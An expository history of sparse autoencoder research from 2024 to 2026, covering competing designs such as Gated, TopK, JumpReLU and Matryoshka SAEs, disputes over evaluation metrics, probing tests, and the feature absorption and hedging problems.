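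## Competing sparse autoencoder designs, April to July 2024, and the tests of 2025

Both 2023 designs used an L1 sparsity penalty, which makes an SAE underestimate the strength of concepts. Researchers call this error *shrinkage*. Statisticians had described it in other methods by 1996, and Wright and Sharkey drew attention to it in SAEs in early 2024. Between 23 April and 19 July that year, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the researcher Glen Taggart published four new designs that dealt with this problem or a closely related one.

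### How an SAE comes to underestimate

If the true strength and the penalty weight are both 1 in the earlier formula for a single latent, the SAE is trained to minimise $(s-1)^2+s$, where $s$ is the strength it reports.

| Reported strength | Reconstruction error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
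| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The total is lowest at 0.5. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) use this case to explain shrinkage in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. The penalty reduces strong and weak concepts by the same amount, so a strength of 4 becomes 3.5, and any concept with a strength of 0.5 or less disappears.

The ReLU causes a related problem, which came up earlier with tied encoders. An offset that stops a latent from firing when its concept is absent also weakens its correct readings. Suppose the reading is 0.3 when the concept is absent, 1 when it is faint and 3 when it is strong. An offset of −0.3 turns these into 0, 0.7 and 2.7. A threshold that sets readings below 0.5 to zero and leaves the rest unchanged would instead give 0, 1 and 3. All four new designs similarly separate whether a latent fires from how strongly it fires.

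### Four designs in three months

Taggart published the first of them, ProLU, on 23 April:

$$\mathrm{ProLU}(m,b)=\begin{cases}m & \text{if } m>0 \text{ and } m+b>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $m$ is the latent's reading and $b$ is a learned offset. An ordinary SAE adds the offset to the reading, which distorts it, whereas ProLU uses the offset only to decide whether the latent fires. This makes $b$ hard to learn. Training adjusts each parameter in whichever direction lowers the loss, but a tiny change in $b$ usually moves no reading across the threshold, so the loss stays the same. Taggart therefore supplied two versions of an artificial slope for training to follow. ProLU kept the L1 penalty, so some pressure to shrink the readings remained.

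Google DeepMind's Gated SAE came out the same week. Its encoder has two parts, a gate and an estimate of magnitude:

$$\mathbf{f}=\mathbb{1}[\boldsymbol{\pi}>0]\odot\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(W_{m}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_{m}\bigr),\qquad \boldsymbol{\pi}=W_{g}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_{g}.$$

The first factor is 1 for latents whose gate reading $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is positive and 0 for the others, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists item by item. To save parameters, the two parts share their directions and differ only in scale and offset. The loss is

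$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2+\lambda\|\mathrm{ReLU}(\boldsymbol{\pi})\|_1+\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\boldsymbol{\pi}))\|_2^2.$$

The L1 penalty applies only to the gate. It may still lower the gate's value from 1 to 0.5, but 0.5 is positive, so the latent fires and the other part can output the full strength. The last term is needed to train the gate because a step from 0 to 1 provides no useful gradient. It penalizes the error in reconstructing the activation from the gate's own values, using a frozen copy of the decoder.

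This extra reconstruction adds up to 50 percent to the compute each training step requires, so the team compared Gated SAEs with ordinary ones that had 50 percent more latents. The Gated SAEs still needed half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction in many of the places they tested, in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

OpenAI's design, TopK, followed on 6 June. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, dropped the penalty altogether. (The paper has a 2025 date because ICLR published it the following year.) Their encoder keeps the $k$ largest readings and sets the rest to zero:

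$$\mathbf{z}=\mathrm{TopK}\bigl(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)\bigr),\qquad \text{loss}=\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2.$$

With $k=2$, readings of 5, 2, 0.4 and 0.3 become 5, 2, 0 and 0. Researchers can set the L0 directly, where previously they had to try different penalties to get the value they wanted. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that every word fragment gets exactly $k$ latents, however simple or complicated it is.

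Google DeepMind returned in July with JumpReLU. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each latent its own threshold $\theta$ and penalised the number of active latents directly:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z)=\begin{cases}z & \text{if } z>\theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad \text{loss}=\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2+\lambda\|\mathbf{f}\|_0.$$

Each active latent now adds $\lambda$ to the loss, whatever its strength. If the true strength is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, an output of 1 gives a total loss of 0.5, an output of 0.5 gives 0.75 and an output of 0 gives 1, so understating the strength doesn't reduce the loss. The number of active latents changes only when a reading crosses a threshold, which is Taggart's difficulty again. But over many activations, a slightly higher threshold turns off a few more latents, and the average loss changes smoothly.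 The team estimated that change from the readings within a narrow window around the threshold.

| Design | Released in 2024 | A latent fires if | What limits the number of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProLU | 23 April | its reading passes a learned threshold | L1 penalty |
| Gated | The same week | its gate reading is positive | L1 penalty on the gate only |
| TopK | 6 June | its reading is among the $k$ largest | The choice of $k$ |
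| JumpReLU | 19 July | its reading passes a learned threshold | Penalty on the number of active latents |

ProLU, Gated and JumpReLU SAEs differ mainly in how researchers train them. With a negative offset $b$, ProLU computes the same function as JumpReLU with threshold $\theta=-b$. A Gated SAE whose two parts share their directions is also equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE.

The functions were not new either. OpenAI took TopK from a 2013 paper by Makhzani and Frey. Konda, Memisevic and Krueger had described the threshold function, under another name, about a decade before Taggart. Krueger is the AI professor who later asked safety researchers why they avoided the usual venues. By the spring of 2024, SAE researchers had a known fault and two old remedies that nobody had applied to it, and several capable groups were looking at the problem. Merton would have expected more than one of them to find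 a solution independently under these conditions.

The groups seem to have been on good terms. An OpenAI researcher told Taggart that they had been working on very similar things at the same time. Rajamanoharan and colleagues thanked Taggart for parallel work "helping give us more confidence in our results," so the work in effect served as an informal replication. OpenAI's paper also credits Anthropic with concurrently finding one of its training tricks, initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder so that fewer latents die. This courtesy doesn't rule out that the groups were hurrying, but there is no direct evidence that they were.

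### Two very large SAEs, sixteen days apart

On 21 May 2024, Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model the company was then selling to the public. OpenAI announced TopK and its GPT-4 results on 6 June. OpenAI's paper cites Anthropic's, but OpenAI had trained its largest SAE on 40 billion word fragments, so it must have started well before Anthropic published. The dates don't show whether either company brought its release forward.

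Gao and colleagues report that only 12 million of the 34 million latents in Anthropic's largest SAE were alive. OpenAI's had 16 million latents, with 7 percent dead by the same definition, leaving about 15 million alive. The smaller SAE therefore had more working latents. This kind of comparison is useful to other researchers, and it was possible only because two companies had done nearly the same thing.

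Outsiders could not repeat either result, and they had to interpret the scores carefully. A common measure is how much of the model's performance an SAE preserves, compared with setting the activations to zero. OpenAI's SAE preserved 98.2 percent by that measure, but zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues preferred to measure the computing power needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does with the SAE inserted. This was about 10 percent of the computing power needed to train GPT-4.

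In its public announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI reported the less flattering figure and acknowledged that many latents had no clear pattern and that it lacked good ways to check its interpretations. Google DeepMind had used the more generous measure for its Gated SAEs that spring, but it was comparing designs with one another, where a lenient baseline is less misleading.

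### How the companies checked one another

Because so many designs appeared at once, each team had to test the others' designs to show that its own was better. Gao and colleagues trained ReLU, ProLU, Gated and TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small. At 32,768 latents, TopK gave a better balance between L0 and reconstruction error than ReLU or ProLU and was about equal to Gated. TopK beat all three on a second measure, how much worse the model predicts text with the SAE inserted.

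In July, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU with Gated and TopK on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. JumpReLU was consistently better than Gated and at least as good as TopK. They called it a "mild improvement". They left out Taggart's design, ProLU, because a competing team at OpenAI had already found it weaker in one comparison. Yet JumpReLU used essentially the same function as ProLU, with a better training method.

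Both companies ranked their own newest design first or tied for first. A team knows how to tune its own method and has less reason to spend weeks tuning a rival's, which probably explains the rankings better than cheating does.

The closest thing to a neutral test came from Anthropic, which had no competing design of its own when it replicated Gated and TopK in June. If anything, the test favoured the old design, which the team had spent more effort optimising. Gated and TopK still gave a much better balance between L0 and reconstruction error, and were about equal to each other. The team published these results as rough work.

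It also looked for side effects, and the table gives the number of latents active on more than 1 percent and more than 0.1 percent of word fragments.

| SAE | L0 | Latents active on over 1% | Latents active on over 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k=50$ | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, $k=20$ | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| Standard | 38 | 13 | 360 |

The Gated and standard SAEs have almost the same L0, so their rows are easy to compare. The Gated SAE had about fourteen times as many latents above the lower limit, though slightly fewer above the higher one. Latents that fire this often are a concern because few concepts are that common. In another TopK run, with $k=100$, the team found dozens of latents that fired on more than a tenth of all word fragments, and most of them made no sense. With smaller values of $k$, the frequent latents were largely interpretable, so the team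 advised aiming for a lower L0.

The team then scored 100 latents without knowing which SAE each came from. They rated each latent from 1 to 5 on how consistent its examples were and how complex its concept was. For complexity, a latent that fires on an opening bracket would score 1, and one for something like feelings of togetherness would score 5. To keep the test blind, they hid the weakest activations, which look different in each design. They found no discernible difference between the designs. If they divided the latents evenly among the four SAEs, each had only about 25, so the test could have missed a modest difference. Automated scoring of 200 to 250 latents from each of four SAEs also showed no disadvantage for the new designs.

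Google DeepMind's blind tests found little difference between the designs. Raters judged 342 latents from Gated and ordinary SAEs and slightly preferred the Gated ones, by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the JumpReLU test, five raters judged 405 latents and found the three designs similar.

These ratings all relied on random samples of latents, which almost never include the few that fire most often. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that fewer than 0.06 percent of the latents in their SAEs fired on more than a tenth of word fragments. In a dictionary of 131,072, that is at most 78 latents. A sample of 135, the number rated for each design, would have less than an 8 percent chance of including one. Yet 78 such latents would make up, on average, at least seven or eight of those active on any word fragment. Anthropic partly avoided this problem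 by examining the most frequently active latents separately.

### Where the improvement came from

Shrinkage accounted for only part of the gap between the old SAEs and the new ones. Two teams tested this by correcting the strengths of the old SAEs' latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze an ordinary SAE and learned a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap with Gated SAEs, and they concluded that the rest came from better encoder and decoder directions. Gao and colleagues kept the same active latents and decoder and calculated the best possible strength for each latent. The strengths in ReLU SAEs rose on average, as expected after shrinkage, but this closed only part of the gap with TopK.

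This is the most valuable agreement of the episode because the finding was less obvious than the claim that a new design beats an old one, and it made each team's starting point look less important. OpenAI's team had read the Gated paper, so its test wasn't blind. But the two teams used different methods and models, which makes it unlikely that a mistake in one team's procedure explains both results.

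Directions that are better for reconstruction aren't necessarily better for understanding a model. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an SAE with an unlimited dictionary that contains a separate latent for every activation the model could produce. Its L0 would be 1 and its reconstruction perfect, the best scores possible, but each latent would just be a copy of one activation, so nobody would learn anything about what the activations have in common.

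They therefore tried other measures, including whether a single latent could detect a known concept in each of 61 sets of labelled text. TopK generally did better than ReLU at this, so the new designs had some support beyond the usual scores. But the team called this measure noisy and said it relied on strong assumptions about which concepts a model should have.

Anthropic went further in June and wrote that existing evaluations "don't get to the heart of what we care about." It wanted to know whether SAEs help people debug a model, steer it or find out how it produces its answers. *Jumping Ahead* made a similar admission in July, so all three companies had now said in print that the scores they were competing on were inadequate.

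Other people nonetheless used the scores to decide what to build. In October a separate team released *Llama Scope* (2024), a large public collection of SAEs for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The team adopted TopK, citing better performance on "canonical metrics such as the sparsity-fidelity trade-off" and on some newer ones.

### The practical tests

A *probe* is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to detect something, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. If an SAE latent already represents the right concept, a probe built on it should need fewer examples and make fewer obvious mistakes than one trained on thousands of raw activation values.

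Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 sets of labelled text. For each task they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between positive and negative examples and trained a probe on those. They compared the result with five kinds of ordinary probe. To avoid choosing a winner by hindsight, they used one set of examples to select the best probe and another to score it, first with only ordinary probes available and then with SAE probes added to the choice. The selection picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. (An extra option can do harm, because the probe that looks best on one set of examples may be worse on the next.)

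They had expected SAEs to lose when there was plenty of clean data, so they made the tasks harder. They cut the training examples to as few as two, made one answer much rarer than the other, and gave up to half the examples a wrong label. SAE probes gave no meaningful advantage in any of these conditions, and on average they did worse than ordinary probes when the test text differed from the training text. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99 where 0.5 is guessing. On French translations its score fell to 0.64, and it didn't fire on the French phrase.

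Anthropic had earlier reported that SAE probes using latents from the whole text slightly outperformed ordinary probes on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues had been using only the last word fragment. When they tried the whole text, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. It fell to 8.7 percent when they also gave the ordinary probes a better way to use the whole text. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels wrote that they had "really wanted SAEs to win," but that promising results for SAEs kept shrinking or vanishing once they had looked hard for a good alternative.

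Their test most relevant to the 2024 contest compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, including Gated, TopK and JumpReLU. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the improvement was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the differences between tasks. *SAEBench* (2025) also tests removing knowledge from a model and separating related facts. According to Kantamneni and Engels, performance on most of its practical tasks does not consistently improve with newer designs.

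Google DeepMind's own test was closer to a safety application. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect users asking a chatbot for something harmful, including users who disguised the request with a *jailbreak*, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others with different jailbreaks. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect. A probe that used one SAE latent could not fit the training prompts. A probe that used about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

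They also ran an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, where it did significantly worse than on the activations themselves. The SAE had apparently lost information about harmful intent. This can happen even when reconstruction error is low, because the small part that an SAE loses may be the part a task needs.

In 2024 Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. After the 2025 results, Smith and colleagues made fundamental SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. They had found SAEs helpful for noticing accidental patterns in their data, and they saw hope in the Matryoshka design of December 2024. But they wanted future work to focus much less on improving the balance between sparsity and reconstruction.

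### How much the negative results prove

The two probing studies support each other less than independent studies would. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both, and both studies relied mainly on versions of Gemma 2 9B and the same public collection of JumpReLU SAEs, so a fault in those SAEs could have affected both results. But Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core tests on Llama-3.1-8B with the TopK SAEs from Llama Scope, and AxBench had found SAEs similarly disappointing for steering. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had also helped create Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, so they had no obvious reason to want SAEs to fail.

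A reader of the *Takeaways* post raised a better objection. Even an ideal SAE, with a perfectly interpretable latent for every concept the model uses, might lose to an ordinary probe. The model may not represent "this headline was on the front page" as a concept at all, or not at the layer the researchers chose. An ordinary probe can still combine hundreds of weak clues, while an SAE probe with 16 latents cannot. On this view, the tests measured whether the model's concepts match the researchers' labels, not whether the SAE found the model's concepts.

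The objection seems correct as far as it goes, and it supports using SAEs to discover things nobody thought to look for. Nanda reaches nearly the same conclusion in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He says SAEs are "pretty great" for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour that researchers had not expected, but that steering vectors and linear probes do better when researchers already know the concept they want to detect or change. That is still a much smaller role for SAEs than many people had hoped for in 2024.

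### SAEs in 2026

SAE research has continued, and it routinely uses the designs of 2024. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), which uses SAEs to study how language models reason, adopts TopK to avoid shrinkage. Every SAE in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK, a variant from July 2024 that removes TopK's main drawback, its fixed number of latents for each activation. BatchTopK takes a batch of $B$ activations and keeps the $kB$ largest readings among them, so a complicated word fragment can have more latents than a simple one. (Kantamneni and colleagues date BatchTopK to the same day as JumpReLU, but Nanda is an author of both papers, so they did not come from unconnected teams.) Researchers have also begun to question the tests, as in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026).

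In 2024, teams at three companies, using different models and separate code, found that the new SAE designs beat the old one on L0 and reconstruction error. Hardly anyone disputes that result. But the teams largely didn't test whether better scores made an SAE more useful, and repeating the same comparison on another model would not have answered that question. Everyone involved could see this shared gap, so it was not due to a lack of knowledge.

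Nanda has described the first half of 2024 as a period of trying to improve "pretty mediocre metrics," from which he doesn't think he learned much. Researchers may have focused on these metrics partly because an accepted score makes priority easy to establish. A team can show a better score in one graph and claim to be first, but if it invents a practical test, it must persuade others that the test matters and may then find that its own method fails. This is a guess, and convenience could explain the same behaviour, since computing an L0 takes minutes and assembling 113 sets of labelled text takes much longer.

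In defence of the contest, each new design was a small change to an existing SAE and easy to try. The larger drawback was that SAEs took up researchers' attention, and Nanda's team spent most of 2024 on them. But the new designs also made the later tests more convincing. Kantamneni and colleagues, and Smith and colleagues, used JumpReLU and TopK SAEs. If they had used the SAEs of 2023, anyone could have blamed the poor results on shrinkage.

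## Two teams with the same Matryoshka autoencoder, December 2024

Researchers compared the SAE designs of early 2024 on L0 and reconstruction error. That December, two teams separately published a design that does slightly worse on those scores because it discourages a fault that improves them. Both teams called it the Matryoshka SAE, after the Russian nesting dolls.

Noa Nabeshima published first, posting *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) on LessWrong. Bart Bussmann commented that he had been working on something very similar and would publish it the following week. He shared one of his main results, answered a question Nabeshima had left open, and offered to collaborate or at least "coordinate on not doing duplicate work." Nabeshima replied that independent validation also seemed valuable, and suggested a call. About a week after the first post, Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda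 (2024) published *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*. They praised Nabeshima's work near the top and described the overlap as "a natural replication in both directions."

The teams then wrote a paper together, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which ICML published in July. Some of its references give an access date of 20 January, so the teams were probably working on it within about a month of the posts. Bussmann, who had been scooped by a week, is joint first author with Nabeshima. They tossed a coin to decide the order, and Bussmann's name comes first.

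It is hard to tell whether Nabeshima's post made Bussmann hurry. Bussmann named his publication date in his first comment, but he may have chosen it before or after seeing the post. Either way, he shared his results before he had a dated post of his own.

Both teams adapted Matryoshka representation learning, a technique that Kusupati and others had published in 2022, which is why their methods share a name. Both also wanted to fix a fault that interpretability researchers had named only in September 2024. A third group, Peter and Søgaard (2025), report in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* that they also explored Matryoshka SAEs independently, because they wanted an efficient way to get SAEs of several sizes. Their paper cites both earlier groups, so readers have to take their word that the work was independent.

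### Feature absorption

The fault is *feature absorption*, in which a general latent stops firing on cases that a more specific latent covers. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named it in *A is for Absorption*. Suppose one latent fires on words that start with E and another fires on "elephant." Both should fire on "elephant," but the SAE can activate one fewer latent by building the "starts with E" direction into the elephant latent. The general latent then fires on words that start with E, except "elephant."

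Suppose the direction for "starts with E" is (1, 0) and the direction for "elephant" is (0, 1). The activation for "egg" is (1, 0), and for "elephant" it is (1, 1). With one latent for each direction, "elephant" needs two active latents with a total strength of 2. A single latent with direction (0.71, 0.71) and a strength of 1.41 can produce (1, 1) by itself. The reconstruction is equally good, but L0 and the L1 penalty are both lower, so training pushes the autoencoder toward absorption.

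The general latent must also not fire on "elephant." An untied SAE can do this with an encoder direction of (1, −1), which gives 1 for "egg" and 0 for "elephant." A tied SAE can't, because its encoder and decoder directions are the same. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reports that tying solved the problem on artificial data, but tied SAEs still showed something like absorption on Google's Gemma-2-2B.

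These gaps are easy to miss because someone who looks at the general latent's strongest examples will see only words that start with E, with no sign that "elephant" is missing. Larger dictionaries tend to make the problem worse because they have more specific latents that can activate in place of the general one.

Nabeshima found a clear example in a small model trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she," "her," "girl" and female names. The closest match in an SAE with 1,000 latents often didn't fire on "Lily" and "Sue," which had their own latents. In still larger SAEs, the general latent split into many latents for particular names.

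### How nesting keeps early latents general

A Matryoshka SAE is one dictionary that training treats as several. The smallest contains only the first few latents, the next contains those and some more, and the largest contains them all. Each must reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside it, and training adds up the errors:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|_2^2.$$

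Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of nested sizes and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. Nabeshima's version adds a sparsity penalty for each size, while Bussmann's sets the average number of active latents directly and adds a term to prevent dead latents.

For the elephant example, the table gives the squared errors on the word "elephant" when the "starts with E" latent comes first, the elephant latent comes second, and the nested sizes are 1 and 2.

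| | First latent alone | Both latents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| With absorption | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Without absorption | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With absorption, the first, general latent does not fire on "elephant," so the smaller dictionary reconstructs nothing. If that latent fires, the smaller dictionary reconstructs half of the activation. An ordinary SAE's loss includes only the column for both latents, where the two rows tie, so the sparsity penalty favours absorption. Under the summed loss, the better reconstruction when the general latent fires outweighs the penalty for an extra active latent, unless that penalty is heavy.

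Early latents appear in every term of the sum, so training pushes them towards concepts that help reconstruct as many activations as possible. Later latents appear in fewer terms and can specialise. In Bussmann's version, the last half of the latents appear in only one of the five terms.

### Two versions of the design

The two teams made different choices about almost everything except the nested loss.

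| | Nabeshima | Bussmann, Leask and Nanda |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Four-layer TinyStories model | Gemma-2-2B |
| Part of the model | MLP outputs, attention outputs and residual stream | Residual stream at layer 8 |
| Latents | About 25,000 | 36,864 |
| Nested sizes | Ten per batch: the full dictionary and nine random sizes | Five fixed sizes, from 2,304 to 36,864 |
| Sparsity | A penalty based on logarithms | BatchTopK |
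| Average L0 | 15, 30 or 60 | 32 |
| Training data | 100 million word fragments | 500 million word fragments |
| Order of latents | Rearranged at every batch | Left alone |

Fixed sizes divide the latents into groups, and no term of the loss stops latents in the same group from absorbing one another. Bussmann's team thought random sizes might prevent this, because the boundaries keep moving. But Nabeshima pointed out that a random boundary rarely falls between two neighbouring latents, so absorption could still happen between them. Bussmann's team suspected that fixed sizes made training more stable.

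Nabeshima reordered the latents to put those that contributed most to the reconstruction first, while Bussmann's team let training determine which concepts went in which group.

### What the two teams found

Nabeshima mainly checked whether a large SAE kept the general concepts found by small ones. One latent in the large Matryoshka SAE correlated at 0.98 with the small SAE's latent for female words. The closest latent in an ordinary SAE of the same size fired only on variants of "she." On average, Matryoshka SAEs also preserved the smallest SAEs' latents better in all but two parts of the model, both near its input.

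Bussmann, Leask and Nanda measured absorption with the first-letter test from *A is for Absorption*. The test takes words whose first letter an ordinary probe identifies correctly and measures how often a single word-specific latent has absorbed the letter. The rate stayed at about 0.03 for Matryoshka SAEs of every size but rose to about 0.29 for the larger ordinary BatchTopK SAEs.

As both teams expected, their Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations worse than ordinary SAEs, which can use absorption to save an active latent whenever a specific concept implies a general one. Nabeshima's often did only about as well as ordinary SAEs 0.4 times their size. Bussmann's team found that, at least for the largest dictionaries, the language model still predicted text about equally well with either kind of SAE inserted. They took this as a sign that the Matryoshka latents captured more of what the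 model uses.

Their probing results were mixed. Probes sometimes got worse when they could use a larger part of the Matryoshka dictionary, even though it contained all the latents of the smaller part. The team suspected its method of choosing latents was at fault but said it wasn't sure how to interpret the result. All the SAEs had similar automated interpretability scores, between 0.84 and 0.88. Matryoshka SAEs did better at removing one concept without disturbing others.

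For the joint paper, Bussmann and colleagues trained larger Matryoshka SAEs, with 65,536 latents, on a different layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with six other designs. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, against 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE. It explained 70 percent of the variation in the activations, and the BatchTopK SAE explained 72 percent. The gap in absorption was wider than in the earlier post, perhaps because the dictionary was larger, but the layer and the L0 had also changed.

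Probing results were also better this time. On 35 tasks, Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK at every L0 and beat all the other designs when few latents were active. It isn't clear which change in the set-up made the difference. The comparisons also covered only SAEs, not the ordinary probes that did so well in the 2025 tests.

The appendix reports less favourable results on models trained to play chess and Othello, where researchers know which facts about the board an SAE ought to find. Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other designs on these models, and somewhat worse at high L0. The paper suggests this may be because the chess model's activations are only 512 numbers long, and gives more weight to the results on Gemma.

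### What the overlap produced

Nabeshima had listed the small language model and limited training data as weaknesses and hoped that someone would test the method on a more realistic model. Bussmann had already done so. Nabeshima had also asked whether the method would work with TopK-style SAEs, and Bussmann's used BatchTopK. A reader of Nabeshima's post alone could reasonably have worried that the improvement depended on children's stories or the unusual sparsity penalty. Bussmann's post made both explanations unlikely.

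Merging the projects also let the teams compare their designs. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs with random sizes and with fixed sizes under otherwise similar conditions and found little difference. Random sizes did slightly worse on probing and on removing misleading correlations, so the team used fixed sizes for its main experiments.

Nabeshima came to doubt the reordering. According to an edit to the first post, the evidence for it had been informal and did not hold up on a second look. Without reordering, the SAEs reconstructed slightly better, did about as well on artificial data and were simpler to code. Bussmann's version had worked without it from the start, so anyone who read both posts had good reason to think it unnecessary.

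The second team had suggested testing whether the smallest dictionary should learn from the larger dictionaries' errors or only from its own. Nabeshima, who had already tried this, replied in the comments that excluding the larger dictionaries' errors had made later latents much less interpretable. The joint paper reports a more systematic test, in which excluding those errors reduced absorption at low L0 but worsened several other scores.

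### The toy-model objection

Both versions rely on the assumption that a small dictionary, with no room for specific concepts, will learn the general ones cleanly. A commenter on the first post showed that this is false even for an SAE with one latent.

In Nabeshima's results on artificial data, the Matryoshka SAE usually recovered the true features, but the latent for a parent concept, such as "starts with E," also contained a little of its children, such as "elephant." The commenter asked why. Nabeshima tried using every possible nested size in every batch, but the mixing remained.

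On 26 December, the same commenter published a simpler test with one parent and two children. The parent was present 30 percent of the time. When it was present, each child had a 40 percent chance of appearing, but the two never appeared together. The commenter trained an ordinary SAE with a single latent, expecting it to learn the parent. Instead it learned the parent plus weaker versions of both children.

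A simple example has one parent, (1, 0), and one child, (0, 1). Of 100 activations, 30 contain only the parent, 10 contain both, and 60 are empty. The SAE has one latent, with tied weights and no offset.

| Direction of the latent | Error on each (1, 0) | Error on each (1, 1) | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the parent alone | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| (0.96, 0.28), a mixture | 0.08 | 0.46 | 7.0 |

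The mixed latent is slightly wrong on the 30 activations with only the parent but much better on the 10 with both. A higher sparsity penalty doesn't help much, because the child never appears without the parent, so the mixed latent fires no more often than the pure one. The mixed latent's strength is 0.96 when the parent is alone and 1.24 when the child is present. Nabeshima had noticed in the first post that parent latents fired more strongly when their children were present, and had listed this as an open question.

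How much this matters depends on how often parents appear alone, which was only 20 percent of the time in the commenter's test. If a child accompanies its parent once in 100 times, the best direction for a single latent is about (1, 0.01), which is almost entirely the parent's. "Elephant" is probably at least that rare among words that start with E. But a general concept can have hundreds of children, and nobody knows the true frequencies in a real language model.

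One commenter questioned whether the mixing was a fault. If a parent feature almost always appears with one of its children, a latent that points towards the typical case seemed reasonable to them, and they didn't think anyone had a good account of how an SAE should behave. The reply was that an SAE should at least recover the true features in simple artificial data, since otherwise there is little reason to trust it on a real model.

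The second team's tests were unlikely to expose the problem, because nobody knows the true directions in Gemma, and the first-letter test detects latents that fail to fire, while a mixed latent still fires. A reader's question about a small oddity in one plot helped more on this point than the second team's months of work.

### From a comment to a new fault

On 30 December, chanind and Demian Till (2024) published a longer version of the argument, *Broken Latents*, which linked to the comment. They found the same mixing in tied and untied SAEs with one latent. They warned against assuming that the latents match true features, but didn't conclude that Matryoshka SAEs were useless. The joint paper mentions "small nonzero" overlaps between parent and child latents in its artificial data, but doesn't list *Broken Latents* among its references.

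By May 2025, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso had developed the objection into a paper, *Feature Hedging*. They named the mixing *feature hedging* and showed that it needs only correlated concepts, not a strict hierarchy. Absorption comes from pressure to activate few latents and gets worse in larger dictionaries, while hedging comes from pressure to reconstruct well with too few latents and gets worse in smaller ones. The small dictionaries inside a Matryoshka SAE therefore reduce absorption but increase hedging.

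To measure hedging in real models, they added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had contained part of a concept that now had its own latent, the old latent's direction should move away from that concept. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement along random directions. Hedging was far more severe in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, and did not reach zero even at 65,536. The smallest nested dictionaries in Bussmann's post and the joint paper had 2,304 and 2,048 latents, both well below 4,096.

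Their remedy was to weight the terms of the Matryoshka loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\beta_m\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|_2^2.$$

Hedging adds some of the child to the parent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some. With suitable weights $\beta_m$, the two errors roughly cancel. On Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues used five nested dictionaries, and gave the largest a weight of 1 and each of the others 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. The resulting SAE did better than an equally weighted Matryoshka SAE or an ordinary SAE on probing, splitting and one of two tests of isolating concepts, and still kept absorption low. Scores on the other isolation test were better with heavier weights on the small dictionaries, and Chanin and colleagues could not fully explain the disagreement. They also showed that one set of weights can't always balance the two errors for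 every latent.

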